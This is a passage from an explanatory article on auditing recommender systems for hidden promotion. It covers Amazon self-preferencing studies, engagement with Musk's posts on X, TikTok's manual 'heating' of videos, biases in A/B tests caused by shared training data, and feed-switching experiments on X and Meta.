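The promoting system crosses the threshold by round 5, while the honest one stays well below it. Krishnasamy and colleagues also give a stricter threshold that allows for errors in the engine's estimates. In this example it would be about 285 in round 10 and 714 in round 20, so the promoting system would go undetected. An investigator most concerned about making a false accusation would use this threshold and recruit more users.

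The proof covers both kinds of mistake. The chance of wrongly accusing an objective engine is at most 2Q/√m. For 20 rounds and 10,000 items that comes to 40%, which is not much of a guarantee, but it falls to 4% with a million items. The bound is loose, and in the simulations false accusations were close to zero. The chance of missing a biased engine shrinks exponentially as γn grows, under three conditions:

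- The number of promoted items, A, is no more than Q.
- The promotion rate γ is large compared with both (ln m)/n and p/(nA), with p taken at round A.
- The number of promoted items that suit each user, added up over all users, is small compared with γnA.

"Large" and "small" here describe what happens as the catalogue grows, so the conditions don't give a minimum number of users for a particular shop. In the example, γ is 0.2 and the two quantities in the second condition are about 0.09 and 0.02. The third condition is harder to meet, because if one of the ten promoted items suits each user, the sum is 100 and γnA is only 200.

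Krishnasamy and colleagues tried the test on ratings from Amazon, Netflix and the film site MovieLens, using a standard algorithm to fill in missing ratings. In the reported settings, 70 cooperating users were enough with the lower threshold and 100 with the stricter one. With the lower threshold, the test could detect promotion of up to about 25 items. Promotion of larger sets was harder to detect because they included something to suit almost anyone. Most of the simulated engines promoted heavily, in 35% to 45% of recommendations, so the test may perform worse on lighter promotion than these results suggest.

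They also tested the obvious alternative, a cut-off for the average rating. It worked when tuned to an engine that used 10% of its recommendations for exploration, but the same cut-off wrongly flagged an honest engine that used 20%. The test based on repeated misses had almost no false alarms at any level of exploration.

Real systems can break the assumption of independent errors. A misleading thumbnail might cause an engine that isn't steering users to overestimate the same video for everyone. A broken feedback loop that no longer receives users' responses might send them all the same default items. Either fault could concentrate many misses on a few items and set off the alarm. The proof gives no guarantee for engines that are neither objective nor biased, so an alarm is a reason to check the items and who gains from them.

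The test also fails to detect promoted items that users like. Suppose the ten promoted items still make up a fifth of recommendations, but only 15% of those recommendations miss, the same rate as for everything else. Together the items collect about 30 misses by round 10, far below the threshold of 110, and 60 by round 20. The operator's goal affects exposure as much as before, but the users' reports don't show it. A count of exposure could still pick these items out, since each reached 40 of the 100 users, but a merely popular item might reach as many.

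## Testing whether the platform's own interests explain the shift

A count of exposure may show that a shop's own batteries reach more customers than any rival's, but not why. The shop may promote them because it earns more on each sale. They may also be good value, or have a long sales record that newer brands lack. To show that the shop's interests caused the extra exposure, an investigator needs evidence linking the two. This can come from comparisons of similar items with different owners, abrupt changes in exposure when the shop's interests change, or documents and code.

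### The same product from different sellers

Amazon runs a marketplace and also sells products on it. In September 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission and 17 states sued the company, alleging that it biased search results toward its own products over ones it knew to be better. *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms* (Jürgensmeier and Skiera, 2024) tested for this bias on Amazon's German, French and British sites.

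They argue that counting Amazon's products near the top of the results is not enough, because those products may be cheaper or better. A fairer test is to compare offers that are alike in everything that should affect their rank, and check whether their rank still depends on the owner.

Their measure of exposure is a position-weighted share across a million common searches:

visibility(i) = Σₖ Nₖ · f(rank of i in search k) / (the same sum over all offers)

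Nₖ is how often people make search k, averaged over a year, and f is the expected chance of a click at a given rank. The test then fits this model:

expected visibility = exp(δ · Amazon + controls + product + date)

"Amazon" is 1 when Amazon is the seller and 0 otherwise. The controls are sales rank, price including shipping, number of reviews, product rating, seller rating and fast Prime delivery. The last two terms account for lasting differences between products and for differences between days. If δ (delta) is 0.048, Amazon's offers are e^0.048 − 1, or 4.9%, more visible than the controls predict.

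When several sellers offer the same product, Amazon shows one listing and names a default seller in a panel called the buy box. The default seller changes every 82 hours on average, so Jürgensmeier and Skiera could compare a product's visibility on days when Amazon was the default seller with its visibility on days when another seller was. The table gives their results for best-selling products from May 2020 to January 2021, with intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

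| Site | Amazon's raw advantage | Advantage after controls | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 11.4% | 4.3% | −5% to 15% |
| France | 21.8% | 4.9% | 0.3% to 10% |
| Britain | 38.6% | −4.0% | −14% to 7% |

Most of the raw advantage disappears. Only the French result is statistically significant, and none of five further German samples shows a significant effect. With eight independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result by luck is about one in three. But some samples were too small to rule out a large advantage. The estimate for 50 battery products was 23.7%, with an interval from −11% to 73%.

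A second study compared 749 products from Amazon's own brand, Amazon Basics, with similar products, each offered by only one outside seller. On average, the Amazon Basics products were 9.6% less visible in unpaid results. After controls, the gap was 46% to 49.5%, depending on the country. Amazon Basics also had 2.9 times the sponsored visibility of its rivals. Jürgensmeier and Skiera conjecture that Amazon might hold its own brand back in unpaid results to avoid looking biased, and make up for it with advertisements.

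An earlier study by Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay found that Amazon's brands ranked higher than comparable products for some search terms. Both results could be right, because favouritism in a few valuable searches might not show up in an average across the whole marketplace. The visibility data also came from anonymous searches, so it could not be used to detect favouritism in personalised results.

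### Sponsored batteries

In *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing*, Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) found a much larger difference in the related items that Amazon shows on product pages. They collected more than 100,000 recommendations from the pages of 5,352 battery products. Some were organic, apparently based on customers' past behaviour, and others were sponsored, in space that sellers had bid for.

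| Batteries | Products | Organic recommendations per product | Sponsored recommendations per product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's own brands | 17 | 46 | 520 |
| Other brands | 5,335 | 11 | 9 |

These averages imply that Amazon's brands received about 1.3% of the organic recommendations and roughly 15% of the sponsored ones. The amplification ratio is therefore around 12, with the organic recommendations as the baseline.

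Part of the gap arises because most other brands had no sponsored recommendations, perhaps because their sellers never bid. Among products with at least one sponsored recommendation, those from other brands averaged 13 organic recommendations and 46 sponsored ones, while those from Amazon's brands averaged 46 and 553. Taking part in the auctions therefore does not explain the whole gap.

The contrast is good evidence that sponsored space gave Amazon's batteries far more exposure than its behaviour-based recommendations did. It does not show that Amazon rigged the auctions or that the organic recommendations were neutral. Amazon may simply have outbid other sellers. When its retail business wins a slot, the payment stays within the company, although Amazon gives up what an outside bidder would have paid. Records of bids and internal payments could show whether Amazon's brands competed on the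 same terms as other brands.

Dash and colleagues also studied the buy box. They asked 200 people in four countries to choose among offers for products where Amazon had won the box without having the lowest price. Participants chose Amazon's offer 31% of the time, but Amazon had held the box for those products more than 80% of the time. This suggests that the algorithm gives Amazon more weight than shoppers do. But the researchers had picked products where a mismatch was likely, and participants, who were not spending their own money, may have cared less about reliable delivery than real shoppers do.

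To count as self-preferencing, a mismatch with users' preferences must also benefit the platform. In another survey by the same group, people preferred the top result on Amazon's website to the product chosen by Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, in 73% of comparisons. This suggests that Alexa's recommendations were poor, but does not by itself show that Amazon profited from them.

### When the controls come from earlier promotion

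Shoppers and ranking systems both use sales and reviews as signs of quality, which is a reason to hold them constant. But when the system keeps learning, sales and reviews can also be results of the favouritism under investigation. If an item received extra exposure last year, and so sold more and collected more reviews, it may now rank highly without a boost.

In this invented example, a shop sells its own lamp and a rival's. In February, it shows each lamp 20 times for every sale that lamp had in January, regardless of who made it. The rival's lamp was shown 1,000 times in January and 5% of showings led to a sale, so it sold 50 and is shown 1,000 times again in February. The shop's own lamp sold 100, so it is shown 2,000 times. The table gives three ways the shop's lamp could have reached 100 sales.

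| The shop's own lamp | Promotion only | Better lamp only | Some of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showings in January | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,250 |
| Purchases per showing | 5% | 10% | 8% |
| Sales in January | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Showings in February | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| February exposure relative to the rival | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| The same, holding January sales constant | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| True effect of January's promotion on February's showings | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.25 |

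If an investigator holds sales constant, the two lamps appear to be treated equally in all three cases, because both get 20 showings per sale. The investigator would then miss the steering in the "promotion only" column, which doubled the lamp's exposure. Leaving sales out shows a twofold advantage in all three cases, so the investigator would wrongly attribute the advantage in the "better lamp only" column to favouritism when it came from the lamp's quality.

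The true effect of promotion could lie outside the range between the two estimates. If the shop's lamp were worse than the rival's, with a purchase rate of 4%, it would have needed 2,500 showings to make 100 sales. Without promotion it would have sold 40 and received 800 showings in February. Promotion would have multiplied its exposure by 2.5, which is more than the raw gap.

This problem may explain part of the surprising result for Amazon Basics. The median Amazon Basics product had about 3.5 times as many reviews as the median rival, a difference that predicts about 55% more visibility in the German estimates. If advertisements generated many of the sales that led to those reviews, the model predicts too much organic visibility for Amazon Basics, and some of the apparent shortfall is an artefact, though the published results do not show how much.

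The buy-box comparison controls better for lasting differences in quality between products, because it follows the same product over time. But Amazon and the other sellers share one listing, with one sales history. If Amazon's time in the buy box improved that history, the benefit would remain when another seller took over, so the comparison would not capture it.

Ratings can be unreliable controls too. Dash and colleagues found that Amazon strikes out some bad reviews of sellers who pay it to store and deliver their goods, on the grounds that Amazon was responsible for the delivery. Struck-out reviews do not count toward the seller's rating. In all four countries studied, Amazon struck out more than half of the reviews with three stars or fewer for sellers using its full service. With those reviews restored, these sellers' average ratings fell below those of independent sellers in India,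 the United States and Germany. Using the displayed rating as a neutral measure of service would therefore count some of Amazon's own decisions as evidence of quality.

January's exposure records would distinguish the columns in the lamp example, because dividing sales by showings gives purchase rates of 5%, 10% and 8%, against 5% for the rival. This applies exposure correction to an investigation instead of to training data. A high position also raises the purchase rate, so an operator could improve on this method by randomising the order of comparable items. Outsiders rarely have exposure records, but they can follow new products from launch, before sales and reviews accumulate, or control for features that promotion cannot change, such as a battery's capacity.

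An outcome test instead compares how well items sell given the rank they received. If Amazon's products need better positions than rivals' to achieve the same sales, the ranking probably places them too high. Jürgensmeier and Skiera ran such a test as a check and found no evidence of self-preferencing. The test doesn't require listing every sign of quality, but it works only if sales result from the rank itself. Advertising elsewhere could raise a product's sales and make a rank that is too high look deserved.

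Even perfect records might not give a clean measure of quality. Dash and colleagues point out that the shop's design can shape people's preferences, so there may be no way to find out what they would have wanted otherwise.

The platform's own products can also gain an advantage without favouritism. *Recommender Systems and Supplier Competition on Platforms* (Fletcher, Ormosi and Savani, 2023) explains that feedback loops can favour popular and established suppliers even when a platform tries to give users the most relevant items. If the platform's own products are among the oldest and best known, they benefit too. To test this, an investigator could compare them with equally old and popular products from outside sellers, though matching on popularity may again hide the effects of past promotion.

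### Breaks around Elon Musk's posts

When an owner's interests change suddenly, an investigator can compare exposure before and after. Elon Musk, who owns X, endorsed Donald Trump for president on 13 July 2024. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) compared engagement with Musk's posts to engagement with posts from other prominent political accounts between January and October 2024.

| Change after mid-July | Musk's posts | Other accounts |
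|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% |
| Retweets | +238% | +152% |
| Likes | +186% | +130% |

The study found a general rise and an additional one for Musk. Relative to the other accounts, his views rose by about 52%, retweets by 34% and likes by 24%. The study drew on more than 56,000 posts, according to The Independent, but they came from only a few accounts.

The main difficulty is that Musk's endorsement followed an assassination attempt on Trump the same day. Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election*, a critique of the study, notes that the study never mentions the attempt. People may have come to X for news of it, and Musk's new role in the campaign may have made his posts more interesting. Pixel Envy also objects that the study used only ten accounts, with Democratic politicians on one side and mostly right-wing commentators on the other. Graham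 and Andrejevic themselves write that nobody can be sure of the cause without access to X's systems.

Earlier events at Twitter suggest that users can cause such a break. *Elon Musk's Twitter Takeover* (2022) found that Republican politicians gained followers and Democrats lost them after Twitter accepted Musk's offer in April 2022. Senator Ted Cruz gained 1,214 followers on the day of the acceptance and 51,405 the next day. Musk did not take control until October, so he could not yet have ordered a change to the ranking. Engagement with contentious accounts rose after he took over, and *Did the Musk Takeover Boost Contentious Actors on Twitter?* (2022) attributed the rise mainly to an influx of sympathetic users, while allowing that the algorithm might have contributed.

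Reactions per view can help separate extra exposure from extra interest. *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse* (2024) used this measure for February 2023. Musk had reportedly assigned about 80 engineers to boost his posts after his post about the Super Bowl did worse than a similar one by President Joe Biden. From 13 to 16 February, views of Musk's posts rose far above their level in the first week of the month, but views of Biden's did not. Musk's posts received more reactions in total, but not more per view.

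That pattern fits a boost better than a sudden rise in interest, which would normally make each viewer more likely to react. It isn't proof, because a popular post may also spread to people who care less about it. A boost would also fit the finding by Milli and colleagues that Twitter's ranked timeline, compared with the chronological one, amplified Musk far more than any other account. Musk denied receiving special treatment. Given the reported order, the jump in views and the flat reaction rate, a deliberate boost in February 2023 is much more likely than one in July 2024.

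The July figures allow a rough version of the same check. Likes per view rose by about 20% for Musk and 46% for the other accounts. Musk's extra gain was mostly in views, which is what a boost would produce, but a wave of casual readers following the news could have done the same. A stronger study would choose its comparison accounts in advance, test other dates for breaks of similar size, and check whether the same people also gained attention on other platforms.

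An owner can also affect exposure just by using the platform. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) found that, shortly before Twitter became X, accounts Musk interacted with appeared in the ranked feeds of about 1.5 more users out of 376 than other accounts, after adjusting for several other traits. This could reflect a rule that favoured Musk's associates, but it could also happen without one, because a reply from Musk brings an account to the attention of his followers and the ranking responds to their engagement.

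### Manual promotion at TikTok

Investigators can use documents to identify a mechanism that they could only suspect from exposure data. TikTok staff could choose a video and have the system deliver a set number of views, which the company called "heating", according to The Daily Beast's *TikTok Reportedly Has a Secret Feature to Make Anyone Go Viral*, which summarises a *Forbes* investigation. Former employees said that TikTok often used heating to attract influencers and brands as partners.

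The D.C. Circuit, a US federal appeals court, later described the practice in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2024), its ruling on the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app. The court wrote that TikTok promotes and demotes videos to serve its "commercial or other goals" and that, according to TikTok, a person reviews each video before it is promoted. This is unusually direct evidence of an external objective.

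The scale of heating is less clear. The internal documents put heated videos at 1% to 2% of videos seen each day. In a statement quoted by Deseret News' *TikTok employees can control what goes viral through heating button*, TikTok said promoted content made up about 0.002% of videos in "For You" feeds. Both figures could be true if the higher one counts views and the lower one counts distinct videos. The average heated video would then have received 500 to 1,000 times as many views as the average video. The figures may also cover different countries or periods.

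People can use a tool for reasons other than its intended purpose. Employees reportedly heated videos by people they were close to, and one such video passed three million views. That would be steering what people see to serve an employee's interest, possibly against the company's. In July 2024 the US Justice Department argued that heating could also serve the Chinese government. *TikTok sent sensitive data on U.S. users to parent company ByteDance* (Hadero and Tucker, 2024) reported TikTok's reply that the government had never proved its claims. The existence of heating shows that TikTok could promote political material by hand, but doesn't show that it did. A log of promoted videos, with the reason for each choice and the person who made it, would be far better evidence.

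### What X's published code can settle

Code has the opposite limitation, since it can show a rule in detail without showing who asked for it or why. When Graham and Andrejevic's study appeared, X's public code had not changed since July 2023, so it could neither confirm nor rule out a change in July 2024. The 2026 releases cannot settle this either, because they describe a later system.

They are still useful for studying X. In January 2026 Musk promised to publish updates with notes every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). In July he promised to publish the entire codebase and let outside reviewers check that it matched the running system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Without such a check, outsiders have to trust that the published rules are the ones in use.

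By late 2026 the code showed the action weights and rules that depend on traits such as an author's follower count or whether two accounts follow each other. A rule naming a favoured account would be easy to recognise, but favouritism the trained model had learned from an earlier boost would be harder to find.

X's May release included a pre-trained model and a program that runs the search and ranking stages together. In principle, an outsider could use them to score the same post under different authors' names. A higher score for one author would not be enough to show bias, because readers may like that author more, so the outsider would also need to compare the model's predictions with readers' behaviour. If the model predicts that 10% of viewers will like the author's posts and only 6% do, it overrates the author, although the cause could be old data rather than a deliberate choice.

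### Good matches and motives

Platforms can reasonably argue that their own items, or items they are paid to promote, can suit users well. Amazon's offers in the buy-box study had better sales ranks than other sellers' offers for the same group of products, and usually came with Prime delivery, which 58% of the British shoppers surveyed said affected their choices. A seller may bid heavily for an advertisement because people who see the product tend to buy it. TikTok says it promotes videos to vary what people see and to introduce new creators. Dash and colleagues add that selling its own products may give a platform more reason to improve them and keep prices down.

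Recommendations can match what customers want and still serve an external objective. Suppose a shop has two equally good lamps and always lists its own first because it earns more on it. Customers lose little, but profit determines which lamp they see first. A platform's reputation is also unreliable evidence of whether it favours itself. In Jürgensmeier and Skiera's survey of 300 British shoppers, 78% believed that Amazon favoured its own offers in search, although the study found almost no evidence of it.

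Effect and intent need separate evidence. An investigator can establish a rule's effect by removing it and measuring the change. To test intent, the investigator can check what the advantage a shop gives its own products depends on. If the shop wants profit, the advantage should be largest where its margins are highest and shrink when a margin falls. If it is trying to recommend better products, the advantage should increase with quality instead. When margin and quality rise together, exposure data cannot distinguish the two motives.

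Internal records can help show whether the platform's own interests explain the shift. If an online shop's staff proposed a boost by email to raise sales of its own lamps, the email is evidence of intent, but the engineers may never have built the boost. The record of a launch experiment is more useful, because it shows how the change affected exposure and which measure managers used to approve it. If they kept a rule that raised profit after learning that customers liked the results less, it would be hard to argue that they had adopted it for the customers' sake.

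## Running experiments that capture what the loop does over time

The usual launch experiment is an A/B test. The operator switches a boost on for a random group of users, leaves it off for a control group, and compares the two after a week or two. Because the assignment is random, the boost very likely caused any clear difference between the groups. But the test measures only what the boost has done so far, and a learning loop can take months to settle. The model may not have retrained yet, and users may still be adjusting. They may also keep new habits and follows after the test ends. If clicks from both groups train the same model, the control group also gets some of the boost's effects.

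### Why the first weeks can mislead

In the car-video model, when users like cars as much as anything else, a boost that eventually fills the whole feed with car videos raises their share by only 2.5 percentage points in the first round, so an operator who stopped the test there would report a small effect.

Early results can also make a harmful change look good. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a search engine whose results became much worse during a test because of a bug. Distinct queries per user rose sharply because people had to search more often to find what they wanted. If the bug had stayed, many users would eventually have switched to another search engine.

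A short test can miss such departures, especially if a change suits some users better than others. Suppose a service gains 100 casual users and 100 loyal users every week. Half of the casual users and 90% of the loyal ones return the following week, so the service settles at 200 casual users and 1,000 loyal ones. A new feed then raises the return rate to 60% for casual users but lowers it to 88.5% for loyal ones.

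| | Casual users | Loyal users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old feed | 200 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| New feed, after one week | 220 | 985 | 1,205 |
| New feed, after three weeks | 239 | 960 | 1,199 |
| New feed, eventually | 250 | 870 | 1,120 |

A one-week test would favour the new feed, even though the service eventually loses 80 users by adopting it. The loss among loyal users builds up more slowly because they normally stay for so long. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) reports a simulation with the same pattern, in which the number of users stayed above its old level until the seventh period and then declined permanently.

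The obvious remedy is to run the test for longer. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021), which draws on experiments at Microsoft, recommends checking whether the effect changes as users get used to the new version and, if it does, usually running the test until the effect stabilises. However, a longer test is more likely to pick up seasonal changes. If people respond differently to a boost in December, that difference can look like learning.

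Simionato (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects*, proposes a way to estimate long-term effects from a shorter test. Users enter the test in several waves, so the operator gets several estimates of the effect after, say, two weeks of exposure. The method averages these, weighting each by one over its variance. If one wave shows a 4% gain with a standard error of 1 point and another shows 2% with a standard error of 2 points, the weights are 1 and ¼, and the combined estimate is 3.6%. The method then fits a curve to the effect as it fades and uses the level where the curve flattens as the long-term estimate. It also estimates the value lost when users leave, because a change that looks good at first and neutral later can still drive people away.

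The waves help measure how users adapt, but a boost also changes the model. Someone who joins in the sixth week gets a model that may already have trained on five weeks of boosted clicks. Two people with the same length of exposure can therefore have had quite different feeds, so an operator studying a boost should record both how long each user has had it and how many times the model has retrained.

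### When both groups train one model

In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) use the term "symbiosis bias" for errors that arise because the versions in a test learn from each other's data. They argue that a test should include the feedback loop within each version, since that loop is part of what the version does, but block the loop between versions.

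The car-video model shows how large the error can be. The table gives the share of car videos in the tenth round under three designs, all with the same 5% boost, a starting share of 50%, and users who like car videos as much as other videos.

| Design | Boosted group | Control group | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the users boosted, one shared model | 62.2% | 60.2% | 2.0 points |
| 99% boosted, 1% held out, one shared model | 69.9% | 68.3% | 1.6 points |
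| Half the users boosted, separate models | 70.1% | 50.0% | 20.1 points |

The last row gives the true effect, the difference between boosting everyone and boosting nobody. In the first row, the shared model learns from both groups' pooled clicks, so the share left for other videos shrinks by 2.5% a round, the average of 5% in one group and nothing in the other. After nine rounds of learning, that share is 0.5 × 0.975⁹, or 39.8%. The boost takes 5% of it, which gives the measured difference of 2 points.

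Running the experiment longer would not help, because the measured effect starts at 2.5 points and drifts slowly downward. An operator waiting for it to stabilise would conclude that the boost does very little. The second row is a holdout, a small group from which the operator withholds a change, often for months. These users never had the boost, yet cars fill 68.3% of their feeds. A holdout is a reliable baseline only if the boost has not skewed the model that serves it. In this example, exposure correction removes the problem.

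Sharing data can also make a new system look better than it is. Suppose a service's current system shows many unfamiliar videos to find out who likes them, and the resulting data adds 3 points to engagement. A proposed system explores less, so its data adds only 1 point, but its better immediate choices add another point. If the service moved everyone to it, engagement would fall by 1 point. The next table applies the simple model used by Brennan and colleagues to these invented numbers.

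| Design | Estimated effect of the new system |
|---|---|
| Shared data | +1.0 |
| Separate data, half for each system | 0 |
| Whole groups of similar users, with 20% of learning between groups | −0.6 |
| True effect | −1.0 |

When the two systems share data, the new one benefits from the other's exploration without bearing the downsides. Separating the data removes that advantage, but each system then learns from half as many users as it would after launch. This halves the value of the data to both, and the system that explores better loses more. The third design assigns whole groups of similar users to one system or the other, so each system learns about a user mostly from people who also use that system.

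Brennan and colleagues found some field evidence of this problem in a test on a recommender with millions of users, which boosted recently published content in some countries but not others. During the test, users engaged more with recent content in control countries where people had watched more of the same content as users in boosted countries. This suggests that data from the boosted countries was changing recommendations elsewhere. The boosted countries showed almost no such pattern, so the influence seems to have run mainly from boosted to control countries. The researchers compared countries before and during the test, and they acknowledge that this does not rigorously estimate how much grouping by country helps.

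In the worst cases of a simulation with 100 users and 1,000 items, sharing data made a system's recommendations look nearly ten times as popular as they would have been if everyone had used that system. The size of the error depended heavily on which two systems were in the test, so no standard correction would work for every platform.

### What better designs cost

| Design | What it can capture | Main costs |
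|---|---|---|
| Long test or holdout | Slow changes in users and in a separately trained model | People drop out, the product changes, and some users keep a worse version for months |
| Measurement after the boost ends | Effects that outlast the boost | The same users cannot join other tests that might affect the result |
| Separate models and data | The effect of a boost on its own training data | Each model learns from less data, and the operator has to run both |
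| Separate items as well | Less influence between groups through shared items | Each group also has fewer items to choose from |
| Whole countries or groups | Learning among similar users | There are fewer units to compare, so estimates are less precise |
| Everyone switches back and forth | The system with only one version running at a time | Effects of one period carry over into the next |

Alternating the whole system is a poor choice for studying a boost that lasts, because effects from one period carry over into the next and spoil the comparison. Training a separate model for each group works best when the groups are the same size. If 5% of users train the new model and 95% train the old one, the new model may do worse simply because it has less data. The operator can avoid this by comparing two groups of 5% and leaving the other 90% out of the analysis. Even then, both models are weaker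 than they would be with everyone's data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) notes that completely isolating the groups is often infeasible.

*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) offers a compromise in which a separate model predicts how likely each data point was to come from the treatment group or the control group. Each recommender then trains on the pooled data but gives less weight to data points that its own group was unlikely to produce. This wastes less data than a strict split, provided the predicted probabilities are accurate, which Brennan and colleagues say may be difficult to achieve in practice.

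An operator that trains a separate model for each group can also tell whether a lasting shift comes from the users or from the model. When the boost ends, the operator switches half of each group to the model trained on the other group's data. If people who never had the boost get more car videos from the boosted group's model, that model has kept the shift. If people who had the boost still choose more car videos with the control group's model, the users have changed, perhaps in their tastes or the accounts they follow. Because a recommender also uses each user's recent history, the operator would have to hide clicks made during the boost from the models for a fair comparison.

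### Seven weeks on X

Outsiders can pay people to change their settings, even though they cannot split a platform's training data. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid users in the United States to do this in the summer of 2023, without X's cooperation. At the time, users could choose between the ranked "For You" feed and a chronological feed of accounts they followed.

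The polling company YouGov recruited people who used X at least several times a month. Of the 6,043 who completed the first survey, 76% had been using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, with equal chances, for about seven weeks, so some had to switch feeds and others kept the one they had. In all, 4,965 completed the final survey.

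This amounts to two experiments. The researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, and the effect of switching it off among the other 3,759.

To study exposure, the researchers also paid volunteers to run a browser extension that collected the first 100 posts from both of their feeds. It ran for 784 people at the start and 599 at the end. An AI model classified the posts by political leaning and account type.

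| Posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Amplification ratio | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% | 1.17 | +2.9 points |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% | 1.03 | +1.0 point |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% | 1.27 | +5.9 points |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% | 0.42 | −15.5 points |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% | 1.22 | +9.1 points |

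The adjusted differences compare the two feeds of the same person, so they do not exactly match the averages beside them. The tilt is relative to the chronological feed. Liberal posts were still about twice as common as conservative ones in the ranked feed, in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans. The fall in posts from news organisations was by far the largest change.

The next table gives the effects of switching feeds on what people thought and did, in percentage points, relative to people who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

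| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritises issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

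All the effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant at the 5% level, and none of those of switching it off are. The estimates are rough, though, with 95% intervals of 0.7 to 8.7 points for Republican priorities and 1.8 to 13.0 for Zelensky. Testing many outcomes makes a chance finding more likely, so Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved this index 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (p = 0.004).

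Neither switch had a detectable effect on a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization, which is the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other party. The estimated effect of switching on was −0.004 standard deviations. The changes in opinion seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to compare groups reliably.

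### Why switching off did not reverse the effect

A significant result in one group and a null result in another do not by themselves show that the two effects differ. If switching off undid switching on, its effect on Republican priorities would have been about −4.7 points, but the estimate was +0.9. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.015 for this mismatch, 0.04 for views of Zelensky and 0.10 for the Trump investigations. This is reasonable evidence of an asymmetry, though it is weaker for some outcomes.

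Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts people followed. Those who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative political activists, whose posts then also appeared in their chronological feeds. People who left the ranked feed kept following the same accounts, including any they had found through it. They saw more news but still saw the activists' posts.

The feeds collected at the end support this explanation. Posts from conservative accounts made up a larger share of the chronological feed among people who had switched the algorithm on than among those who had stayed chronological. The difference was 9 percentage points, a relative increase of 60%, with a wide 95% interval of 2.6 to 15.5 points. The two groups' chronological feeds had not differed in this way before the experiment.

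A chronological feed can carry traces of earlier ranking, because ranking can change which accounts people follow. Suppose conservative accounts supply 15% of someone's chronological feed before they try the ranked feed and 24% afterwards. If those accounts supply 27% of the ranked feed, the amplification ratio is 1.8 against the first baseline but only 1.13 against the second. An auditor who used only the second baseline would miss most of the shift, because the person's follows had already changed.

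The experiment does not directly show how long the new opinions last, because it did not turn the algorithm on and then off again for the same people. Instead, it compared people who had chosen different feeds beforehand. Those on the chronological feed were slightly older, used X more often and were more likely to have a college degree (63% against 56%). Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but the groups may have differed in ways that the survey did not measure. People who turn off an algorithm may care more about controlling what they see, and may respond differently when it comes back on.

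The researchers had to rely on most participants' own reports of whether they had kept to their assigned feed. About 85% said they had done so always or most of the time. The extension confirmed the setting for 89% of the people who ran it. People who had to switch feeds were slightly more likely to drop out than those who did not (22.7% against 20.9%), but further checks suggested that this difference did not produce the main findings.

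The ranker is also out of date, because X has changed its system a great deal since 2023. The experiment doesn't measure what would happen if X switched everyone to a chronological feed, because the participants were a tiny fraction of users. X's model continued to learn from everyone else, and creators had no reason to change what they posted.

The experiment is strong evidence that the ranked feed tilted what people saw and good evidence that it changed some opinions, but it does not show that Musk intended either. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological one, so a system built to find engaging posts may have favoured conservative activists because their posts drew more reactions. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political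 positions* (2026), thinks the change in attitudes may be a by-product of competition for attention. Twitter's ranking also favoured the main right-wing parties in most of the countries studied in 2020, before Musk bought the company. But a deliberate boost could have produced similar feeds.

### Switching off the algorithm at Meta

Before the X experiment, the best-known test of a feed algorithm's political effects had found no effect. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that test, which was run with Meta during the 2020 US election. The researchers moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one and followed them for three months.

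The switch changed users' feeds considerably. On both platforms, users saw more political content and more material from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and sources with politically mixed audiences. Users spent much less time on both platforms. Yet the researchers found no significant change in affective polarization, political knowledge, views on issues or other key attitudes.

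The Meta result agrees with the X experiment, where switching the algorithm off also had no clear effect on attitudes. But everyone in the Meta study began with the ranked feed, so it could not measure the effect of first exposure to the algorithm. If years of ranking had already influenced which pages people followed and what they believed, three months without it might not be enough to undo that. The result therefore doesn't establish that feed algorithms have little political influence, although many readers took it that way.

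It is unknown whether this happened at Meta. The result on X makes it plausible, but Facebook's feeds depend more on friends people know offline, and the ranking has less influence on who those friends are. The algorithm may have had little effect on attitudes there in the first place. An experiment that introduced ranking to people who had never used it would help settle the question, but such people are hard to find on a platform where the ranked feed is the default.

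### Reordering the feed from outside

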